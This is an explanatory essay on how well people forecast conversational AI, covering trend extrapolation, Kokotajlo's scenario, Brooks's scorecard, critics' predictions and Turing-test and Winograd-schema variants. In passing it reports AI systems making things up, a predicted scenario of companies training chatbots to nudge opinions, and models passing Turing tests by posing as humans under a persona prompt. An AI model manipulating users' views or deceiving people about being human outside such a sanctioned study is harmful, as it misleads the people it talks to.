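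The Forecasting Research Institute is running a larger test called LEAP, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). For the second round, reported in *Wave 2* (2025), it questioned 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The experts included economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people from industry.

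The panel does not appear to have published accuracy scores yet. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the first repeat of an earlier question. Repeated questions will let researchers see whether the same people change their predicted dates when AI improves or keep predicting that an advance is the same number of years away.

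## Did extrapolating trends do better than judgement?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that continues the recent trend. Extrapolation has a good record with measurable quantities, such as the price of computing or how well a program predicts text. It is less reliable for predicting conversational ability, because someone has to judge what level of the measured quantity a machine needs to hold a conversation.

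### How the method works

A forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, fits a curve to its past growth, and extends the curve to the level at which they expect the milestone. If the quantity doubles every d years and has to grow k-fold, it will reach that level in d × log₂(k) years. For example, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or 15 years if each takes 18 months.

A forecaster can be badly wrong about the level needed and still get a reasonable date. With a doubling every 18 months, someone who sets the level ten times too low will be only about five years too early. Mistakes about the growth rate can change the date more. If each doubling takes three years instead, a 15-year wait becomes 30 years.

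The forecast can fail because growth speeds up or slows down, or because the quantity reaches the chosen level but the milestone doesn't happen. For instance, computers had a billion bits of storage by the time Turing predicted, but no program could yet play the imitation game as well as he expected.

Some forecasters first predict a general measure of ability, then use it to predict a test score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares these "two-step" methods with "one-step" methods, which predict the score directly from computing power or release date. The extra step helps only if the general measure closely tracks the score.

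### Moravec and the price of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought AI had progressed slowly because its computers were too weak. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he points out that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while AI researchers kept using machines that performed about a million instructions a second. John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed new ideas.

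Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got ten trillion operations a second. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion.

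In the book, Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing and predicted that $10 million supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and that $1,000 home machines would do so by 2030. Computers reached that speed at both prices before the predicted dates. Moravec (2004) notes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine of that speed for about $6 million. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do about 11 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though only on work that splits into many parallel calculations.

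The hardware was available before programs could hold a conversation. A faster computer would only have made the Loebner Prize programs of 2004 deliver their prepared replies sooner. The programs lacked a good way to learn conversation from large amounts of text.

Moravec predicted the supercomputer for 2010, but he is often said to have predicted humanlike machines for that year. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), for example, an imaginary Moravec announces "strong AI" for about 2010, which would be at least 15 years too early. One heading in Moravec's own book reads "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028, though the text beneath it may refer only to the power of a personal computer. In the book's first sentence, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he predicts that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

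In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected fast enough hardware to be cheap, so he evidently did not think the hardware would be enough by itself. His forecasts of general intelligence are still unresolved, but 2028 is only three years after GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute test.

### Meena and the perplexity curve

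Google researchers found a measure much more closely related to conversation than computing power is in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes Meena, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations.

Meena also shows why Moravec's hardware was not enough. Training it took 164 passes through its text, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter for each piece of text. The Virginia Tech machine would have needed about 500 years. Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998. He suggested that factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning, and manufacturers would then copy the results into the robots. A machine a thousand times faster than Virginia Tech's could have trained Meena in about six months.

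The researchers trained Meena to minimise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word or piece of a word:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1, and the best version of Meena scored 10.2.

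Adiwardana and colleagues measured conversation itself by paying raters to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had said. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. A chatbot's score was the average of its percentages for sensible and specific replies. Judging specificity was necessary because a trivial program that answered only "I don't know" and "ok" was sensible 70% of the time, more often than DialoGPT, a real chatbot.

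People scored 86% in free conversation, and the version of Meena with the lowest perplexity scored 72%. Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times, scored 56%, although the researchers tested a different version from the one that had competed. Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the score. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that the human score was potentially within reach if they could lower perplexity further. They gave no date and said it was unclear whether the relationship would hold at lower perplexities.

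Meena's developers then raised its score from 72% to 74% by changing how it chose among possible replies, and to 79% by adding a rule against repetition. These changes closed half of the gap to the human score without making the model any better at predicting text, so the curve relating perplexity to score applied only to one way of choosing replies.

The human score was also an easier target than a Turing test. The raters knew they were talking to a chatbot and were not instructed to expose it. Some conversations were only 14 messages long, including greetings and goodbyes.

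Later chatbots supported the broad forecast. Language models became much better at predicting text, and five years after the Meena paper, GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute test. But it passed only with a persona prompt, and perplexity can't explain the prompt's effect, because the model was the same with and without it. Companies had also begun training chatbots to give answers that people rated highly, which is a different goal from predicting the next word. Jones and Bergen did not rate individual replies, so their results don't show when a chatbot first reached 86% on the Meena scale.

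### Good forecasts of the wrong thing?

Perplexity itself was fairly easy to forecast. On a 2021 Metaculus question about One Billion Word, a standard collection of test text, 41 users predicted a best perplexity of 21.4 for January 2022, and the result was 20.25. On another 2021 question about a different collection, WikiText-103, 26 users predicted 15.5 for February 2023, and the result was 14.8. Both forecasts were about 5% too cautious.

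In *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), Barnett, who also wrote the Metaculus question on Kurzweil's bet, fitted a straight line to the performance of language models and found that it would reach "human-level" within a decade. He warned that he was only extending the line and did not necessarily believe the result. He measured how well models predicted text, so GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test doesn't show whether his line was right.

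Critics of such trend lines object that you can't tell from a model's perplexity what it can do. Before GPT-3, nobody could have told from the curve at what point a model would write usable code or follow instructions it had never seen. Defenders reply that researchers can measure how perplexity relates to particular skills, as Google did with Meena. But that requires models that have begun to show the skill, and a forecaster predicting ten years ahead usually has none.

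More recent work on test scores also supports this. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* extrapolated average scores over a tenfold increase in computing, with an average error of 6 percentage points. The errors were larger over larger increases in computing, and the method needed models that had already made some progress on the test.

### Kokotajlo's five years

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made a much more detailed forecast in August 2021. For *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the earlier years had happened as he described. He said he fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

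He extrapolated the size and cost of future models from published trends. For the chatbots, he asked what companies would obviously do next with a program that predicts text. He expected them to train it to chat, then let it write notes to itself and search the web, and then have several copies work together. The essay therefore combines extrapolation with judgement, so what he got right can't be credited to extrapolation alone.

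Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the results with Kokotajlo. The verdicts below follow his own where he gave one, and are otherwise based on comparing his statements with events.

| Year | What Kokotajlo expected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Large AI companies turn their language models into chatbots | Right |
| 2022 | Chatbots are erratic and not very useful, but people pay for the fun | Partly right; OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT in 2023 |
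| 2023 | Huge excitement, with assistants and companions supposedly just around the corner | Right |
| 2024 | Growth slows because chatbots already have most of the users who enjoy them | Wrong |
| 2024 | Companies train chatbots to nudge people's opinions | Wrong, as far as anyone knows |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Partly right, but three years too late |
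| 2025 | Developers focus on letting models work longer before answering | Right |
| 2026 | Assistants finally do useful work | Right |
| 2026 | Assistants learn from games and play video games with their users | Wrong |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Right, but too low |
| 2026 | Chatbots and personal assistants merge | Right |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk about their pains, pleasures and grievances | Partly right |
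| 2026 | Rival political camps have their own chatbots and internet services | Wrong |

In total, six predictions were right, three were partly right and four were wrong. Some of the correct ones were vague. The prediction about "useful work" came with no criteria for judging it, and the one about huge excitement over AI would fit almost any year of the 2020s. The prediction about the number of users is more impressive because it was specific and, in 2021, far from obvious.

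The Diplomacy forecast was only partly right because the program Cicero, which played well in 2022, faced people who didn't know it was a machine. Kokotajlo recalls that its developers feared people who knew this would talk it into giving up its position. He was also wrong about how assistants would develop, since companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead of games. He had not considered how expensive it would be to have a model process a video game's images, or how little a company would earn from it.

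He made his worst error about chatbots by abandoning a trend that would have been more accurate than his judgement. In a note added the day after he posted the essay, he cited a forecast that the chatbot market would grow by about 30% a year and predicted that it would grow faster. Yet the story has growth slowing by 2024.

An outside grader reached a similar overall result. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers 35 statements about 2022 to 2024, on all subjects, and marks 19 as fully right, nine as partly right and seven as wrong. Seven of the nine statements about 2022 were fully right, but only seven of the 16 about 2024 were. The grader found Kokotajlo better at predicting technology than its effects on society, and thought he had generally underestimated the models.

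The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough. One of the predictions that most impressed the grader was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier and Kokotajlo count it as a miss.

### Were the successes picked out afterwards?

People read Kokotajlo's essay today largely because so much of it came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then immediately lists exceptions. If twenty people had written such scenarios in 2021, each with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed was 64%. Far fewer than twenty similarly detailed scenarios seem to exist, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but forgotten ones are hard to count.

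A less famous forecaster graded himself in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025). He gave himself a D for his first prediction, that a post written by AI with little prompting would get at least 30 upvotes on the forum LessWrong in 2022. Kokotajlo made a similar prediction for 2025, with a threshold of 100 upvotes, and he doesn't think it came true either.

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, published with several co-authors in April 2025, is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone could check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by his own organisation, the AI Futures Project, found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, so he had overestimated the models this time, after underestimating them in 2021.

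Few people extrapolated trends to make dated forecasts about dialogue, which is the main reason it is hard to find one that clearly failed. The conditions attached to forecasts may also hide some failures. In 1974 Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer as powerful as the brain in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take about 20 years with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. Neither effort took place, so nobody can score either forecast.

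Forecasters had little data from conversation tests themselves to extrapolate from. Programs passed at most about 15% of the time in the Loebner Prize of 2000, and the 2008 winner passed 25% of the time, with only 12 judges. A straight line through those two figures reaches 50% in 2028, which looks like an excellent forecast, but the date would have been 2015 if the 2008 winner had fooled one more judge and about 2168 if it had fooled one fewer.

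## Did the sceptics predict better?

For decades, sceptics were right that machines would not soon converse as people do, but most of them, including Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, gave no dates. More recent critics made claims specific enough to check, and language models soon did several things these critics had said they could not. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, has kept the most careful record. In January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions, which he has graded every year since. Many readers thought him very pessimistic, but he now thinks his date for a good conversational agent was too early.

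### "Not before" and "by"

Most of Brooks's dates mark the earliest year in which something could happen. Such a prediction is easier to get right than a deadline, because it is correct even if the event happens late or never.

Suppose a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving each year. One forecaster is 90% sure that it won't arrive within five years, and another is 90% sure that it will. Scoring them fairly means restating both forecasts as probabilities of arrival within five years and comparing them with the forecast of someone who knows only the yearly rate.

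| Forecaster | Probability of arrival within five years | Chance of being right | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not within five years" | 10% | 77% | 0.19 |
| "Within five years" | 90% | 23% | 0.63 |
| Knows only the yearly rate | 23% | – | 0.18 |

The first forecaster will probably be right but can expect a slightly worse score than someone with no opinion about this particular milestone, a difference that counting correct answers would not show.

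Predicting that something will happen by a certain date can be as safe as predicting that it won't happen before one, if the deadline is distant enough. "By the year 3000" is hardly riskier than "not before next week". But people who set deadlines for AI usually choose dates within a few decades, and nobody alive today will be able to check a forecast for 3000.

A "not before" date can also be correct but much too early. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he calls this a solid prediction but probably "wildly optimistic", since the share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also expects to mark his earliest dates for people on Mars as "not wrong", though he now thinks they were much too early. He is open about this, but a count of the correct predictions on his scorecard doesn't show how early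 the dates were.

One remedy is to ask forecasters who say "not before" a certain date to give a deadline too. Brooks sometimes gave both, but of the 20 dates in his 2018 table on robotics and AI, 14 are earliest dates (including one "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050), five are deadlines and one has no label. Three of the deadlines are for when people would start criticising deep learning, the neural-network method behind language models.

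Another check is how often the earliest dates turn out to be wrong. If a forecaster is 90% sure of each one, about one in ten should be wrong, so a long run without errors suggests that the dates are too safe.

Journalists have not always made these allowances. The technology news site Slashdot wrote that three of Brooks's spaceflight predictions were accurate because the earliest dates he gave for them had passed. Hiltzik (2024) wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that Brooks's predictions as a whole had held up very well.

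Still, forecasters deserve credit for giving an earliest date for an event when well-informed people expected it sooner. Brooks (2025) lists predictions that executives made up to 2017 about self-driving cars, and every one that had come due by the end of 2024 had failed. His caution about cars therefore had some value, but he had less reason to be cautious about conversation.

### Brooks's conversational agent

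In 2018 Brooks predicted an agent that would keep track of long-term context and would not easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. He thinks robots need at least ten years of steady improvement after a demonstration, but he allowed only two for the conversational agent because people already had devices to run it on, such as Amazon's Echo speaker.

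At the start of 2024, he judged that half of this had happened. People could now talk aloud with ChatGPT, and it didn't fall into recognisable patterns, but it had no memory beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he wrote, "I was too optimistic." He thought language models would need something like a memory for past events, and probably continuous updates to the model itself.

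But companies had added memory to their assistants by then. In February 2024, OpenAI began testing a feature that let ChatGPT save facts about a user for later conversations. In April 2025, it extended the feature to draw on past conversations as well as saved facts. That year, Google and Anthropic also gave their assistants ways to recall earlier chats. These systems store information outside the model and supply some of it when the user returns. The model doesn't change, and it can miss something that a friend would remember.

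Brooks's date looks about right by the wording of his 2018 prediction. Forecasters usually loosen their criteria when they grade themselves, but in 2026 Brooks used a tougher standard, an agent that sounds as if it understands people's lives, feelings and expectations. His original prediction did not mention understanding, emotions or continuous updating.

Brooks may have been too generous in judging the other half of his prediction. Regular users of chatbots learn to recognise their stock phrases and repeated sentence structures. Judges in a 15-minute Turing test may not notice these, but someone who talks to the same assistant for months probably will. If they count as "recognisable patterns", the agent Brooks described has still not arrived.

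Brooks did not say whether "2025" meant "by 2025" or "no earlier than 2025". The memory features came in time for the first reading, but on the second, a critic could say that ChatGPT's first memory feature came a year too soon. Judged only on memory, his laboratory date of "no earlier than 2023" was wrong, because Facebook released BlenderBot 2, a chatbot that kept notes on earlier conversations, in July 2021. BlenderBot 2 was much worse at conversation than ChatGPT, though, so it probably fails the condition about patterns.

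### The next big thing

Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers about it. He counts large language models as this next big thing. The key paper behind them appeared in June 2017, and although ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he says it became the big thing only during 2023. He admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. Even in January 2023, he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

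Read literally, Brooks's prediction has not come true, because large language models are a form of deep learning. But when a reader objected in 2018 that deep learning would not go away, Brooks replied that he meant the methods would stay and the excitement would move to a "new poster child". The excitement did move, so his claim of success is fair, though the clarification made the prediction easier to satisfy.

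He was less precise about the Turing test. He predicted that the press and researchers would "generally mature beyond" it as a measure of progress no earlier than 2022, and added, "I wish, I really wish." This prediction could have failed only if they had abandoned the test before 2022. He later ruled that they had moved beyond it, because the test was missing from the excited coverage of ChatGPT in 2022 and largely missing from the press in 2024. That is debatable, since Jones and Bergen's three-party results appeared in a leading journal in 2026 and hundreds of people have forecast on Metaculus when a machine will pass.

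### Achievements that differ from the promise

In 2025 Brooks added a category to his scorecard, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened sooner than he predicted but in a different form than everyone had expected. His main example is the driverless taxi. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do. When thousands of traffic lights failed in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for help that responses were delayed, and the cars added to the congestion. Brooks argues that companies had promised cars that needed no such help, and in 2026 he wrote that he wants to count his predictions in these cases as accurate.

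That is reasonable where he stated the condition in advance. In 2018, for instance, he defined a flying car as one that can also drive anywhere an ordinary car can, so an electric helicopter doesn't count. The practice is riskier where the condition became clear only later, because the forecaster could then find a reason to disqualify almost any success. An independent grader could avoid this by giving two marks, one for whether the event happened as worded and one for whether it was what people had been led to expect.

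GPT-4.5 met the criterion of a 50% pass rate in a Turing test, but only with a persona prompt. If it were marked separately on meeting the criterion and on being the kind of machine people had expected, it would pass on the first. It would fail on the second if people had expected a machine that didn't need such a prompt.

### Can a machine pass without a human life?

Kapor bet against Kurzweil partly because he thought a machine without human experience could not pass the Turing test. The cognitive scientist Robert French had argued in more detail in 1990 that only a computer that had experienced the world as people do could pass, and had described how a judge could expose any other machine.

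French's judge prepares by asking many people questions that depend on associations they are barely aware of. How good would "Flugblogs" be as the name of a computer company, or of air-filled bags that you tie to your feet to cross a swamp? If someone calls you a "trubhead", is that a compliment? Does holding Coca-Cola in your mouth feel more like pins and needles in your foot or like cold water on your head? The judge then puts the same questions to both hidden partners and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the average is the human. French argued that a machine might guess a few answers but could not match the whole pattern without a human body and a human life.

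Results from short tests count against French's conclusion. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have no such life, yet judges took them for the human more than half the time in games of five and fifteen minutes. But those judges mostly made small talk, and none brought a list of questions with average answers to compare against. No one has given a recent model the longer test that French's argument calls for. The machine did badly in the Canterbury experiment, which had no time limit, but it was an older model with an unconvincing persona, so the result doesn't show that it failed for lack of experience.

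French's argument has a weakness even on its own terms. Language models learn from enormous amounts of writing, including what people write about swamps, insults and fizzy drinks, so they may pick up many of the associations without having a body. The scoring rule could also favour the machine. Any one person's answers differ from the average because people have their own tastes and histories. To win, a model only needs to give answers closer to the average than its human opponent's, and a model that has learned from millions of writers might manage that.

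French himself had shown that a mindless program could use a list of average answers to pass a variant of the test in which the machine is the judge. This suggests that data about human experience can sometimes substitute for the experience. A researcher could easily check the original claim by putting a few hundred of these questions to a model and to a sample of people.

In his 2000 review, French wrote that nothing had come remotely close to passing an unrestricted Turing test, and he doubted that robots would ever simulate people perfectly. He did expect machines to take part in all human activities eventually, and thought they might raise ethical dilemmas "one day in the far future". The first successful five-minute tests came 25 years later. French was right about the programs of his day, but his forecast can't be scored because he gave no date for a pass and "far future" is too vague.

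The philosopher Richard Purtill had been even vaguer in the early 1970s, when he wrote that a machine able to answer any question in the imitation game was "immensely improbable" in the foreseeable future. If the foreseeable future means twenty or thirty years, he was right, and more accurate than Simon, Minsky or Good.

### What language models could not do

Critics of language models have usually found a question that a child could answer, shown that a model gets it wrong, and argued that the failure reveals a lack of understanding. The failure is evidence about the model they tested. Critics make a forecast only when they say that later models will fail too.

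In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus examined GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. In one example, the model had to say what follows from the statements that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield. The next month, Marcus wrote that the model's representations were "thin and unreliable". By 2025, a reader had tried the published examples on a newer model and found that it handled them all correctly.

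When GPT-3 came out later in 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found new failures. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they described how the model wrongly predicted the result of stirring lemonade with a cigarette and then produced nonsense. They argued that GPT-2 had the same weaknesses.

Alexander described this in *My Bet* (2022) as a cycle in which a critic says that a task requires true intelligence, a bigger model does the task a few months or years later, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. Marcus admitted to having a "shtick" in his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, and pointed out that much of the work was also Davis's.

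Marcus also offered to bet Alexander that if GPT-4 had basically the same design as GPT-3 but more data, he and Davis would need only a day to find "lots of examples of failures" in reasoning about objects, time and causes. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, because he agreed that they would find them. Marcus would almost certainly have won, since two experts who spend a day looking for mistakes will find some in any imperfect system. Alexander expected later models to fix particular failures, but they could do that and still have others.

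In 2025 Marcus defended a broader claim. He said his main point in 2022 had been that more training data alone would not solve reasoning or stop models from making things up, and that this still seemed true. He also objected that published examples are a poor test, because companies can train later models on them. That is a good reason to test models on new questions, but it doesn't make the old questions evidence of a permanent limit.

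His claim about data is hard to score because companies changed several things at once. They gave models more data, trained them to reason at length before answering, and gave them access to search engines and other software. Some models proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026, so they can clearly reason, but their success doesn't show that data alone would have been enough.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder forecast on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He said everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. About a year later, GPT-4, which learned mostly from text, answered such questions easily, so his example was wrong. LeCun has continued to argue that machines need to learn from more than text, and he may be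 right about robots or about intelligence in general.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested GPT-3 with absurd questions and reported the results in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for *The Economist* in June 2022. The model gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the record for walking across the English Channel, and suggested that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast. He called such answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, the model had no idea that it had no idea. He thought most people never noticed this because they asked easy questions.

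GPT-3 failed partly because it had not been told to reject nonsense questions. Slides on the National Academies website show an experiment by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who told GPT-3 that it would answer "Nonsense" to such questions. With that instruction, it answered "Nonsense" to the Channel question and still correctly said that Barcelona hosted the 1992 Olympics. Later chat models apparently handled Hofstadter's examples without the instruction, according to *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, although they still frequently made things up.

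In the essay, Hofstadter wrote that machines were "at least decades away" from knowing themselves well enough to be conscious, so this was not a failed forecast about conversation. He also said that his record of predicting the future was unimpressive and asked readers not to hold him to the estimate. He allowed that networks that could also see, hear and act might one day recognise absurd questions.

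Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year. In a 2023 interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he said he had never thought deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that this "just shows that I'm naive". He now feared that machines would soon eclipse people. Part of him thought this would take five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

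Hofstadter had been surprised before. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997, and Hofstadter later said he had been "dead wrong". In 2014 he told Google's researchers that AI terrified him and that Kurzweil's forecasts might be right, so his published criticism of GPT-3 gave an incomplete picture of what he expected.

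### Sixteen out of seventeen

At the end of 2025, Marcus reported that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for the year were correct. He graded them himself, as he had his earlier predictions about GPT-4, which he said had largely held true for every model released in 2024.

The score is plausible. If "high confidence" means 90%, a well-calibrated forecaster would get 16 or more right about half the time. But the first two predictions in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* are that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year and that no single system would do more than four of the tasks in a bet Marcus had made about AI in 2027. Such predictions rule out little. In a comment to Marcus, a reader rewrote them as an enthusiast's forecasts that could be true at the same time as the originals. General intelligence "could arrive as soon as 2026", and a single system might do "up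 to 4" of the tasks in 2025.

Marcus disagreed with a prominent forecaster, Elon Musk, who had guessed in 2024 that an AI smarter than any one person would probably exist by around the end of 2025. But most people in the field did not expect it that soon, and anyone who had predicted each year since the 1950s that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year would have been right every time.

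Other verdicts in Marcus's review of the year depend on who is judging, including his claims that GPT-5 was "underwhelming" and that AI agents had not become reliable. Kurzweil gave himself 86% for predictions that volunteers marked as true less than half the time, so outside grading would be useful for Marcus too, but no independent count of his 17 predictions appears to exist. Marcus predicted that his forecasts for 2026 would be less accurate than those for 2025, because researchers had become more open to ideas other than language models.

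## Why did the definition of the milestone keep changing?

People wrote most of the stricter definitions before March 2025, when GPT-4.5 passed most of its five-minute, three-party games, and the first big change to Turing's test made it easier. This is mostly evidence against the accusation, often made by AI enthusiasts, that critics move the goalposts by replacing a test as soon as a machine passes it. Most of the changes were meant to repair a particular fault, such as games that were too short or programs that dodged every question. The few changes that followed a success are harder to judge, because a success can also expose a fault that nobody had noticed.

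### An easier test in 1991

The organisers of the first Loebner contest limited each conversation to a single topic and told judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who refereed the contest, describes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* how hard it was to say what counted as natural. One suggestion was to allow anything a judge might say to a stranger on an aeroplane. Under that rule, a judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but would not be allowed to ask whether Washington is bigger than a breadbasket.

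These limits made the programs harder to expose. The winner's topic was "whimsical conversation", so judges could mistake its nonsense for whimsy. When Shieber asked its programmer, Joseph Weintraub, how he would expose it, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, a test the rules forbade. Five of the ten judges thought the program was a person, and three thought a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare was a computer.

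The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, had warned in 1985 that limiting the judges' questions leads people to overestimate existing programs, and the contest proved him right. Later organisers dropped the limits after a program had done well, which made the test harder but only restored the rules Turing had published in 1950.

### Longer games and tougher questions

Turing didn't specify how long the games should last, how many there should be or, as The New Atlantis points out, how qualified the judges should be. Most later proposals fill these gaps with demanding conditions, such as the two-hour interviews in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet or the determined judges in Metaculus' 2022 question.

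*The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) suggests 30-minute conversations, or letting the players continue until they are certain. It also suggests that each player choose the topic for half of the conversation, and that a player who won't follow the other's topic should risk failing. These topic rules would stop programs from changing the subject, whereas the fixed topics used in 1991 shielded programs from hard questions.

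Some critics doubted that more time would be enough. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the computer scientists Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern complain that Loebner programs used jokes and wordplay to evade questions, and that two people can read the same long transcript and still disagree about the verdict. They also disliked that the machine has to lie, for example by making up a height when a judge asks how tall it is. They wanted a test that had right and wrong answers and required no pretending.

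### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque proposed such a test in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example in 1972. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two and contain an ambiguous pronoun. Changing the word changes what the pronoun refers to. This is the best-known pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
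- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other. People see this at once, usually without noticing any ambiguity.

The machine gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the first thing mentioned would be right about "big" and wrong about "small", so it would average 50%, no better than guessing. The test also had to exclude sentences that word associations could solve. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant is unsuitable, because pills can't be pregnant. To pass, a machine would have to score close to 100%, as people do.

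Levesque and colleagues considered claiming that any machine that passed was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense", but settled for saying that it would be doing something we call thinking when people do it. They expected success to require a lot of common-sense knowledge and a way to reason with it. They were less clear about statistical methods, accepting whatever works in one passage but saying in another that a program using statistics alone would not be in the spirit of the test.

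The only Winograd schema contest took place in 2016 and offered a $25,000 prize. In a qualifying round before the actual schemas, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts. The best program got 58% right but needed 90%, so the organisers awarded no prize and held no second round, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

Three years later, machines had beaten the challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy on a standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The successful programs were language models trained first on large amounts of text and then on similar pronoun problems.

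Two of the original proposers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped write that paper, as did Gary Marcus. They concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. Word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, although the people who wrote the sentences had tried to prevent this. The paper also cites experiments in which language models did much worse once researchers tightened the scoring and removed leftover clues.

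Other researchers warned the proposers at the start that a pass might mean little. The proposers decided this themselves only after machines had passed, so going by dates alone, it looks like moving the goalposts. But in February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter had already written to Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that year that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than chance.

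The better explanation is that the schemas were meant to measure common sense, but programs could solve them without having much of it. Still, Kocijan and colleagues went too far in doubting that the result was progress towards common sense. The method behind it, training large networks to predict text, also produced the models that now pass short Turing tests. The 90% score in 2019 was good evidence that the method was improving quickly, but not that a program could hold a conversation.

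### Questions about a television programme

Marcus proposed his replacement for the Turing test in June 2014, within days of Eugene Goostman's success. In an interview broadcast by WKNO FM (2014), he called the test "kind of a gullibility test" and suggested having a machine watch a television programme or a YouTube video and answer questions about it. For example, the machine might have to explain why a character in *Breaking Bad* considered having someone killed, which it could not do by joking or changing the subject.

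According to Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus and two colleagues gathered about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. The group decided that no single test could measure intelligence, just as no single event measures athletic ability, and agreed on a competition with several events. The proposals included Winograd schemas, school science exams, and a task in which a robot builds something from instructions and explains what it did.

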